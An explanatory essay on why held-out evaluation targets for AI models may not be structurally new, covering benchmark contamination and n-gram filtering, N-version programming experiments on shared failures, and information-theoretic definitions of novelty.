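# Held-Out Evaluation Targets and Convergent Design: When an Unseen Test Is Not a New One

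## What a held-out target is supposed to show

A held-out target is a program, problem, molecule or other task that evaluators keep out of an AI model's training data. Success on such a target is the usual evidence that a model generalizes, meaning that it can handle cases beyond the ones it learned from. Convergent design, a concept familiar from engineering and biology, is the tendency of designers who work independently but face the same specification, physics or costs to often arrive at similar designs. Because of this tendency, evaluators who withhold a particular target can't withhold everything that resembles it, and the model may already have had a good deal of practice on similar targets.

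A large language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, its training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens shared by four of the models. The corpus contains web pages, source code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and about 10 trillion of its tokens are machine-generated. The training cutoff is the date when developers stop adding material to the training data.

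Testing on unseen items is much older than language models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as a simple trick in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. In the classic version, both sets deliberately come from the same source. A program that learns from half of a hospital's X-rays and does well on the other half will probably do well on more X-rays from that hospital. The test was meant to establish only that, but evaluators of language models often want to draw much broader conclusions.

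A more basic reason to hold targets out is that models can recite test items they have memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models (models that have been through only the early, text-predicting stage of training). Each model got a few solved questions from a benchmark, then a new question, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test set with their official answers, although none of them appeared in its input. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, together with their reference solutions, and in one of them it preserved a typo from the original. When every recited item was marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.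 This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items without having memorized them.

Forecasting tests show a similar pattern. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough questions to compare was 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events that resolved before its training cutoff than on later ones.

The obvious remedy is a target that cannot have been in the training data. Computer security offers an especially clean example in the zero-day vulnerability, a flaw in a program that nobody knew about until someone found it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used zero-days largely because tests on known flaws can't easily separate skill from memory. In a few such tests, their model had referred to published walkthroughs. They write that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must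 be genuine". Such a discovery does rule out copying, but it doesn't show that the model would do as well on a flaw unlike any earlier one. Carlini and colleagues themselves attribute part of the model's success to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" and note that there are only so many classes of vulnerabilities.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

People who call a target unseen may mean any of four things:

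- The text is absent: the training data contain no copy or near-copy of the target's wording or code.
- The target postdates the cutoff.
- The target is private, so that only its owner and the evaluator can read it.
- The target is new in structure: nothing in the training data shares the features on which a solution depends.

Outsiders can rarely check that a text is absent from a model's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) surveyed 30 models and found that the developers of only 9 had published enough for others to judge the overlap between training data and test items.

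Cutoff dates need careful reading. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two for each Claude model: a "training data cutoff" for all training data, and an often earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these are January 2026 and August 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the same model was trained on data up to August 2025. An evaluator who relied on the help page would treat a program from October 2025 as unseen, although the training data may well include it. Even a correct cutoff date doesn't guarantee that text published later is new, because people constantly republish and rewrite older material. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), itself a benchmark of newly published text, acknowledges that recency alone does not establish a clean test set.

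Evaluators can control whether a target is private. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that benchmarks commonly keep a private set of items alongside the public one so that developers can't train on the private items. But keeping a target private only limits who reads it, and doesn't affect what its author had read before writing it.

An invented example shows how the first three meanings can hold while the fourth fails. Suppose a shipping company writes a date parser in June 2026, a small module that reads timestamps such as 1996-12-19T16:39:57-08:00 and converts them to the company's internal format. The code is in a private repository. It was written five months after the cutoff of the model under test, and its comments, variable names and error codes appear nowhere else. An evaluator deletes the module, shows the model the rest of the repository and asks for a replacement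 that passes the company's tests, and the model succeeds.

The timestamp format, however, comes from a public standard. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne and Newman, 2002) fixes the order of the fields and the number of digits in each, and lists the number of days in every month. It allows a seconds value of 60 only for a leap second, and it rules out an hour of 24, which the broader ISO 8601 standard permits. It reserves the offset "-00:00" for cases where the writer knows the time in UTC but not the local offset. The appendices include C code for identifying leap years and finding the day of the week for a given date.

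A programmer who follows all this has few decisions left. Almost any parser for the format has to split the string, convert the fields to numbers, check each number against its range, apply the leap-year rule and adjust for the offset, in roughly that order. The standard lists the awkward cases that the company's tests are likely to check. The company's programmers still choose names and error codes, and whether to accept a lower-case "t" between date and time, though the standard discusses that option too. Anyone who has read the standard and a few public parsers already knows everything that matters for writing this one.

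So the model can write a working date parser, and it did so without copying the company's. The test gives little evidence about whether the model could write a parser for a calendar the company had invented, in which the length of each month depended on the previous month's cargo.

### How filters remove copied test items

Developers try to keep public test items out of their training data, usually by n-gram filtering. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Developers delete any training document that shares a long enough run with a test item, because it probably contains a copy. This became standard practice with the GPT-3 models of 2020, according to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on translated training text.

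*K2-Horizon* describes a current version step by step. The team splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, an accompanying passage, and builds an index of the token runs in them (eight tokens long for the questions). A program looks for the same runs in every training document and extends each match token by token to find the full overlap. It then scores the overlap, with extra weight for rare runs and a stricter standard for short test items. If a document scores 0.85 or higher, the team removes the entire document. In the datasets that the team had finished cleaning, this removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of those matches scored 0.95 or higher, which means they were close to exact copies. The filter seems to catch such copies well, but the team says it will not find a test item that someone has paraphrased or translated.

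The filter compares strings, but two texts can pose the same problem without sharing a long string. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3], and the reference solution uses a loop and a stack of unfinished lists. A document in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, solves the same problem with a function that calls itself on each inner list. The wording, variable names and control flow differ, but anyone who understood the document's program could easily solve the test item.

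Spiesberger and colleagues call such a training item a semantic duplicate of the test item. They collected many such pairs, using a language model as judge and checking a sample by hand, and ran the published filters on them. The 13-gram filter from GPT-3 removed 0.10% of the pairs for MBPP and 6.09% of those for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. All the methods they tried, combined, removed 0.57% and 10.87%. Matching shorter runs of tokens would not solve the problem, because almost any two Python programs share a run of three or four tokens.

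Private targets have a further problem, because a developer can only filter its data for items it has. The K2-Horizon team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which it reports results. A developer can't scan for a parser that its owner keeps secret, so any similar parsers stay in the corpus even if the secret one was never there.

### The argument

The date parser is one case of a general argument:

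1. The target's designer worked under constraints that earlier designers also faced.
2. Designers under such constraints tend to arrive at similar structures.
3. Earlier designs, or descriptions of them, are in the model's training data.
4. Exposure to similar structures raises a model's success on the target.

So success on the target is weak evidence about targets whose structure is new.

"Weak" can be made fairly exact here. Let G be the hypothesis that the model can solve structurally new targets of about this difficulty, and S its success on the target at hand. By Bayes's rule, observing S multiplies the odds on G by

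$$\frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a model with the general ability solves the target nine times in ten, and a model without it one time in ten. The ratio is 9, so an evaluator who started at even odds should become 90% confident in G after a success. Now suppose that relatives of the target in the training data let the model without the general ability succeed seven times in ten. The ratio drops to about 1.3, and a success should leave the evaluator only 56% confident. In this second case, a failure would be more informative than a success, since it would lower the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 25%.

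All four premises have to hold for the same target, and each is an empirical claim that could be true of date parsers but false of proteins. The four premises require different kinds of evidence.

An evaluator can usually find out whether earlier designers faced the same constraints by checking how old the specification, hardware limits and budget are. Earlier designers did not face the same constraints if the target must follow a rule or work with a device that did not exist at the time.

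Convergence is harder to establish, because similar designs may have a common source. The best evidence would come from comparing the designs of several teams that worked to one specification without contact. If the designs differed in the very parts that make the target hard, that would count against the premise, however similar the rest was. The evidence would be less clear if the teams had learned from the same textbook, since some of the similarity would then be common descent (similarity through copying or inheritance). That distinction matters less to an evaluator than to a biologist, because a similar design in the training data may help the model however the similarity arose.

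To show that earlier designs are in the training data, an evaluator has to search it for both matching strings and equivalent content. This is possible for open models such as K2-Horizon and Olmo 3. For most other models, an evaluator can show only that similar designs were public before the training cutoff, which suggests they are probably in the training data but doesn't prove it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends that benchmark builders investigate exposure to "similar data" as well as keeping a held-out set.

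To measure the effect of exposure to a target's relatives, researchers need a controlled experiment that trains one copy of a model on those relatives and another on unrelated material, then tests both on the target. Observing that models do better on targets with many known relatives isn't enough, because common problems may simply be easier. Holding out the target doesn't protect against the effect of exposure to its relatives. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call the growing practice of using knowledge about coming evaluations at training time "training on the test task". They do not regard it as malpractice, and it doesn't require any leaked test items.

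Such an experiment should also include a target with a new structure. If training on relatives raised success on that target by just as much, the model would have learned something general from them, and the conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true.

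## Why independent designers arrive at similar designs

Suppose two shipping companies each write a parser for the public timestamp format, and their programmers never meet. If the argument's second premise is right, the two programs should be very similar. They probably will be, but there are several possible reasons for the similarity, and not all of them count as convergence.

The designs are similar partly because the specification leaves the programmers few decisions. Physical and performance limits can have the same effect. Anyone who has to sort a file too big for a computer's memory will probably read it in pieces, sort each piece and merge the results. Evolution follows no specification, yet it has produced the same active-site arrangement in some unrelated enzymes.

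Shared education also leads to similar designs. Two programmers who need the leap-year rule will write the version they learned at school, and they may look up a harder algorithm in the same book. Finally, one programmer may have copied the other's code, or both may have taken it from the same public library and changed the names.

Similarity due to copying is common descent, even when the copying is hidden, while similarity due to the specification and the limits is convergence. A shared textbook falls somewhere in between. It is hard to distinguish these sources by reading the finished code, because a correct leap-year rule looks the same wherever it came from. Arbitrary details are better evidence. If two parsers contain the same pointless check or the same misspelled comment, the cause is probably copying, because no constraint explains the match.

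In the 1980s, software engineers ran experiments with isolated programmers and a single specification, though they were interested in reliability and not in design.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the finished system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on the output. Reliability calculations for such systems usually assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

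In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 Pascal programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other but could use any reference books. Each program then had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of tests for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

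They ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests. Each run produced 241 values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. Even by this strict standard, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on each of two inputs, eight programs failed. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so leaks between classmates can't fully explain the shared faults.

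Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the programs had to use. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of the points, but forgot that this angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson attributed these shared faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They didn't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

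The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and three former students. They objected that the programmers were students working on a class project, that nobody had imposed a proper development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in an experiment of their own.

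Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The acceptance tests were only an entry check, and the students had done their own testing before that. The programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than the UCLA group had reported for its own programs. Failures in a program by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience still coincided with failures in a program by a student with none. An experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not published a test of whether failures coincided.

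I think the reply succeeds on everything except size. Knight and Leveson themselves wrote in 1986 that their result applied only to small pieces of a large system. An evaluator can reasonably apply it to a date parser, but not to a private codebase of a million lines.

The most useful part of the dispute for understanding design is the argument about the length of the specification. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms. The UCLA team reported that when an algorithm was given as a figure, programmers generally implemented it from top to bottom. The team had also decided against using different algorithms, partly for performance reasons, since they might cause timing problems in the flight computers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the resulting designs were "for all practical purposes, identical". They had removed all information about algorithms from their own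 specification, and in their opinion the 27 programs differed greatly in structure, algorithms and data structures. Both judgments are informal and come from Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, though the first rests largely on the UCLA team's own words. If they are right, designers produce near-copies when a specification fixes the method but have considerable freedom when it fixes only the required behavior.

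### Why isolation doesn't make failures independent

Hardware engineers often assume that duplicate parts fail independently, because wear and stray radiation strike each part separately. Programming errors come from human reasoning, as Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, so assuming that separately written programs fail independently needs a different justification. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) use a short calculation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to show why there usually isn't one.

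Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. Hard inputs have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. Now draw two programs separately. For any fixed x, the failure of one says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, however, the input X is also random, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(X)² over all inputs:

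$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The second step uses the definition of variance. The squared mean is the value independence would give, and the variance is the excess over that value, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. A random program then fails on a random input with probability 0.001. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on the same input with probability 0.001², or 0.000001. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must belong to the hard 1%, which raises the second program's chance of failing on it from 0.001 to 0.1.

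For one plausible-looking spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee found that a voting system would need 17 versions to reach the reliability that five would give if they failed independently.

The derivation doesn't assume that programmers talk to each other, share textbooks or copy each other's work. Two people on different continents with no common schooling would still tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs, as long as some inputs were harder than others for the whole population. But the calculation doesn't explain why an input is hard. A high θ might reflect real difficulty or a bad rule that everyone learned from the same book. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that nobody can normally calculate θ for a new project, because that would take a large number of independently written programs.

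Project managers can try to reduce the excess by making the teams work differently, say with different languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)).$$

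A covariance can be negative, so two programs written by different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose method B also fails with probability 0.1, but on a different 1% of inputs. Then the two programs never fail together. This advantage depends on the methods having different hard inputs, and a manager who asks one team for Python and another for Pascal can't assume that they do.

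### The same specification, given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write files, run programs and correct their own work. They combined 23 models, run through five agent systems, with three programming languages (Python, Rust and Pascal), for a total of 69 configurations. Each had to write one program that passed 200 acceptance tests, as in 1986, and 48 succeeded. Most of the other 21 produced either no usable program or one that crashed at once.

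On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometric error. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, the circumcircle can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The specification was clear enough here, but the geometry was hard. Two other conditions involve comparing angles at limited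 precision, and Ron and colleagues consider the specification of these ambiguous. Some programs compared the angle on one side and others compared the angle on the other, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. The students who compared cosines in 1986 had run into a very similar problem.

Voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three from the 1986 programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Voting would have gained nothing if the programs had all made the same mistakes. But when two programs in a group share a mistake, they outvote the third. The programs shared mistakes much more often than chance would predict but much less often than copies would, so both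 experiments only partly support the premise.

The repetition with agents is weaker evidence of convergence than the original experiment. The 27 students had ordinary schooling in common, but the agents' models share far more. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the confounding factors. Knight and Leveson also published their specification, so some of the models may have been trained on it, perhaps along with other people's solutions. If two models both learned the circumcircle shortcut from the same web page, their similarity comes from that shared source and is not evidence of convergence.

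It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes simply from sharing a single specification. People often suggest this as a cause of common mistakes, but according to The Shape of Code, no known published study tests the idea. Such a study would have to give some teams a second specification, written independently by other people from the same requirements.

### Do shared failures mean shared designs?

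The evidence so far is mostly about failures, while the premise is about designs. Two programs can fail on the same input for quite different reasons, and two with the same design can fail on different inputs or not at all. This is a serious objection, and the experiments include examples for and against it.

The four students who compared cosines made the same design decision. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one program fail. Anyone who looked only at coincident failures would have mostly missed this similarity. Knight and Leveson also found coincident failures caused by seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

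Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced a case of this kind in the 20 programs of the NASA experiment. Each program had to work out which face of a four-faced instrument carried a faulty sensor, and it did so by checking a relation at each of the six edges where two faces met. A faulty face would normally cause failures at its three edges. Five programs went wrong when four edges failed, but in different ways. One kept a running total that counted each failed edge twice, and its programmers had never considered that the total might reach eight. Another took the first failed edge it found on face A and ignored any explanation that didn't involve that edge. Two more, from different universities, treated four, five and six failed edges as a single case, in which one program reported a failure of the whole system and the other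 did nothing.

So at least three different algorithms missed the same awkward case. This is good evidence that programmers find the same things hard, which is what Eckhardt and Lee's θ describes, but much weaker evidence that they solve problems in the same way. Only two of the 20 programs lumped the cases together, though those two do look like convergence in design.

Because the method counts failures, it also can't measure how similar programs are when they never fail. Most programs in the 2026 repetition never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex. If there are only a few ways to write a correct program, correct programs may well resemble each other more than faulty ones do.

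Shared mistakes could even work against the larger argument. If many earlier programs use the circumcircle, a model that has learned from them may use it too, and do worse on a new target than a model that had to work out the geometry itself. Ron and colleagues didn't examine where the agents got the mistake, so this is speculation. Still, a high rate of shared failure isn't automatically a reason to expect an inflated test score, because Premise 4 requires earlier designs that help.

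Better evidence would come from comparing the designs themselves. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. Its similarity measure, CodeBLEU, gives 20% of its weight to matching runs of tokens and 80% to the grammatical structure of the code and the way data move through it. In C++, where identical programs would score 1, two solutions to the same problem scored 0.55 on average if they came from different models and 0.76 if they came from the same one. The solutions differed mostly on the surface and less in control flow and the movement of data, as one would expect if the problem dictated the method but not the wording.

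Two C++ programs for unrelated problems would also score well above zero, so the score of 0.55 doesn't measure shared design alone. Many of the models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and the stronger models' solutions were less similar to those of other models. Common descent is again an alternative explanation, since the models were presumably trained on much of the same public code.

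In the study, even a prompt that asked for unconventional solutions barely changed how similar the programs were. The choice of model had a much larger effect. If a language model wrote an evaluator's private target, testing that same model may involve little more than asking it to repeat its usual design choices.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured failures, and the two measures agree only loosely. About 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Voting among five solutions achieved only 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. When the team inspected the faults by hand, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often shared a root cause, much as the four cosine programs did.

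*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) looks for convergence in neural network design and lists 14 features, each invented three to five times by different research groups. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention still had four separate origins under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no authors in common. I wouldn't rely much on this, because researchers read papers from other fields, and one group could have taken the idea from another even if they shared no authors. The list also includes only features that recurred, so it doesn't show how many never did.

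This evidence supports premise 2 reasonably well for small, tightly specified modules, where the specification or the mathematics determines most of the design. For larger, loosely specified programs, there is strong evidence that designers share difficulties but little evidence that they share solutions. To apply the premise to a particular target, an evaluator has to consider how many reasonable ways there are to build the parts that make the target hard.

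### How often a new design would match an old one

Designers don't have to agree very often for a new design to have a precedent. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose there are five workable designs for some module, and designers choose among them independently with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Two designers make the same choice with probability

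$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.355.$$

Only 35.5% of pairs of designers agree, so someone who compared two programs might well conclude that convergence was weak. With five equally popular designs, only 20% of pairs would agree. The other 15.5 percentage points come from the uneven popularity of the designs, which has the same effect here as uneven difficulty has in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

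A model's training data, however, may contain many earlier designs. If there are 20, a new design that uses option i has no precedent among them with probability $(1-p_i)^{20}$. The chance that a new design matches at least one of them is therefore

$$1 - \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{20} \approx 0.95.$$

Even if the new designer picks one of the two rarest options, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 earlier designers already picked it.

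This assumes that the 20 earlier designers chose independently. If 19 of them copied the first, the training data contain 20 versions of one design, and the chance of a match falls back to 35.5%. Copying among the earlier designers therefore makes a precedent less likely, although copying by the new designer makes one nearly certain. An evaluator who counts public programs similar to a target should try to find out how many are copies of each other.

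The result also depends on what counts as one design. Suppose a larger program involves ten independent decisions, each with the same five options and the same probabilities. The chance that any of the 20 earlier programs matches the new one on all ten is less than one in a thousand, but the chance that each of the ten choices appears in at least one of the 20 is about 61%. Whether such a program is new depends on whether the difficulty lies in the separate parts or in fitting them together.

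## New wording and new structure: definitions and hard cases

An evaluator who calls a target new is comparing it with something, in some respect. Novelty is therefore a relation between three things: the target, a body of training data, and a way of representing both. A representation keeps some features of an item and ignores the rest. Write $t$ for the target, $D$ for the training data and $\delta_r$ for the distance between two items under representation $r$. The target's novelty is its distance from the nearest training item:

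$$N_r(t, D) = \min_{d \in D} \delta_r(t, d).$$

A target can be far from every training item under one representation and identical to one of them under another, so a claim that it is novel means little unless the evaluator specifies the representation $r$.

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if all properties count equally, every pair of different objects is equally similar. Take $n$ objects and treat every possible set of them as a property that its members share. There are $2^n$ such sets, and any two different objects appear together in exactly $2^{n-2}$ of them. By this count, a date parser has as much in common with a chess program as with another date parser. One pair can be more alike than another only after someone has decided which properties matter.

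### Six ways to compare two programs

Suppose a date parser has to identify leap years, which are divisible by 4 and, if divisible by 100, also by 400. One programmer writes this rule as a single line. Renaming the variable from "y" to "year" changes the text but not the sequence of tokens, if the comparison ignores names. Splitting the line into three nested conditions changes the syntax tree (the grammatical structure of the code) but not the method. Another programmer might get the same output with a different algorithm, using a calendar library to count the days from one New Year's Day to the next and checking for 366.

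Researchers who look for duplicated code sort such pairs into four types of clone. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these types. They match the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What two matching programs share | Clone type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Everything except spacing and comments | Type 1 |
| Tokens | The same sequence of elements, with different names | Type 2 |
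| Syntax tree | Most of the structure, with some statements changed, added or removed | Type 3 |
| Algorithm | The method, however the programmer arranged the code | Type 4, if they also do the same job |
| Input–output behavior | The same output for every input | Type 4 |
| Specification | The same written requirements | None |

Two relations that matter to an evaluator have no separate type. Two programs can use the same algorithm for different jobs, such as merging sorted lists of customers and merging server logs. Two programs can also meet the same specification but behave differently, as when one date parser accepts a lower-case "t" and another rejects it.

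The specification level is easy to overlook when the code is private. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of open-source programs modeled on seven of Adobe's creative applications. Their developer reportedly built them with help from Anthropic's Claude. Adobe's source code is secret, but its specification for Photoshop's file format is public, and ArtCraft's image editor uses it. It is still unclear how closely the project kept to public material.

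A short distance at one level doesn't guarantee a short distance at the next. Meeus and colleagues gave several open models the openings of functions from their training data and let them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs, usually ten, and counted a match if at least 80% of the outputs agreed. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that this behavior test flagged as matches, and 66.9% of the functions that the text comparison flagged failed the behavior test. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because a small bug or a difference in formatting was enough to prevent a match.

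### The level that a solution uses

An evaluator should choose the level that a solution depends on, which varies with the task. Suppose the shipping company from the earlier example gives a model its whole private codebase and sets two tasks. The first is to replace the date parser, and the second is to find out why customers whose cargo lands on 29 February get two invoices. Replacing the parser depends on a public standard that many programs already follow, while explaining the invoices depends on how the company's port and billing modules pass dates to each other, and nothing similar may exist anywhere. Only the second task may therefore involve a new structure, even though the codebase is private in both cases.

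*Textual novelty* means a large distance when $r$ is the text or tokens. *Structural novelty* means a large distance when $r$ keeps only the features that a solution to the given task depends on.

Under the second definition, if a task has more than one solution, a model can use whichever is most familiar, so the target is only as new as that solution. The duplicate invoice might come from a subtle mismatch in when two modules end the day, but a programmer might also find it by noticing a loop that runs once too often, which is among the most familiar kinds of bug. An evaluator has to think of the shortcuts as well as the intended solution, and can never be sure of having thought of them all.

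The minimum in the formula also doesn't distinguish a target with one relative from a target with a thousand. That difference may matter. In the Olmo 3 experiment, Python functions whose behavior the model reproduced in different wording had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, while functions it reproduced in neither wording nor behavior had about 14. This comparison is a good reason to report family support (the number of known cases in the target's structural family) alongside the distance to the nearest case, though it doesn't prove that the extra relatives helped.

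### Measuring what the training solution leaves unexplained

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures novelty by information, which seems to remove the need to pick a level. The algorithmic complexity of a string, $H(s)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The relative complexity $H(s_1 \mid s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $s_1$ when it gets $s_2$ as input. Chollet then considers two programs for a task. $\text{Sol}_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and $\text{Sol}_{\text{test}}$ is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The *generalization difficulty* of the task is

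$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol}_{\text{test}} \mid \text{Sol}_{\text{train}})}{H(\text{Sol}_{\text{test}})}.$$

If the shortest test solution takes 10,000 bits, and 500 bits of instructions are enough to produce it from the training solution, the difficulty is 0.05. It is essentially zero if the training solution already passes the test, and close to 1 if that solution is no help at all. (Chollet's verbal definition calls the ratio the fraction "explained" by the training solution, but the formula gives the fraction that remains unexplained.)

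Choosing the shortest training solution can discard information that would help on the test, as Chollet illustrates with points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labeled false, and 0.15, labeled true. A very short rule that fits both is "true if x is greater than 0". The rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one.

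A language model keeps a great deal that any single training task didn't require. For a held-out target, Chollet's second version of the formula is therefore more useful. It adds the system's initial state to the input:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(\text{Sol}_{\text{test}} \mid \text{Sol}_{\text{train}}, IS_0)}{H(\text{Sol}_{\text{test}})}.$$

If $IS_0$ is a trained language model, it includes whatever the model learned from its training data. A timestamp parser would score near zero under this formula even if the evaluator provided no examples, because the model already contains most of the solution.

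No program can compute these quantities exactly. Suppose a program could calculate $H$ for any string. A second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the second program is itself a description of that string and is far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity can't be above a million bits. This contradiction shows that the first program doesn't exist.

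Evaluators can only estimate an upper limit on $H(\text{Sol}_{\text{test}} \mid \text{Sol}_{\text{train}})$, which they can get from any working program that turns a known solution into the new one. They can show that a target is less new than it looked by writing a short program of this kind, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Mathematicians have determined the extent of this problem for the normalized information distance, a close relative of Chollet's ratio. This distance between two objects is small if a short program can turn either one into the other. According to *The similarity metric*, it captures, up to a small error, every similarity that a very broad class of other distances would detect, so in principle it covers tokens, syntax trees and algorithms at once. But *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) proves that no program can produce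 estimates that converge on its value from above or from below, and *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (2020) rules out approximation as well. In practice, researchers replace the shortest program with the output of an ordinary file compressor. Common compressors mainly find repeated strings, so an evaluator who uses one is more or less comparing text, and would find little similarity between the one-line leap-year rule and the version that counts days.

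### Three hard cases

**One algorithm in two languages.** Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a program translated from Python into Lisp would have quite low similarity to the original, although most people would agree that one derived from the other. If the algorithm is the hard part of the task, the Lisp target is familiar to a model that has seen the Python program. A translated target is unfamiliar if the new language makes the task hard. For example, a Python programmer can let several parts of a data structure refer freely to one another, but the Rust compiler enforces strict rules about which part owns which data. A direct translation may not compile, and the programmer may have to redesign the structure.

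**Two problems can have nearly identical text and opposite answers.** In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can always win by removing one stone and then leaving a multiple of four after every turn. If "wins" is changed to "loses", a player wins by leaving one more than a multiple of four. The pile of 21 already has that form, so the first player loses against good play.

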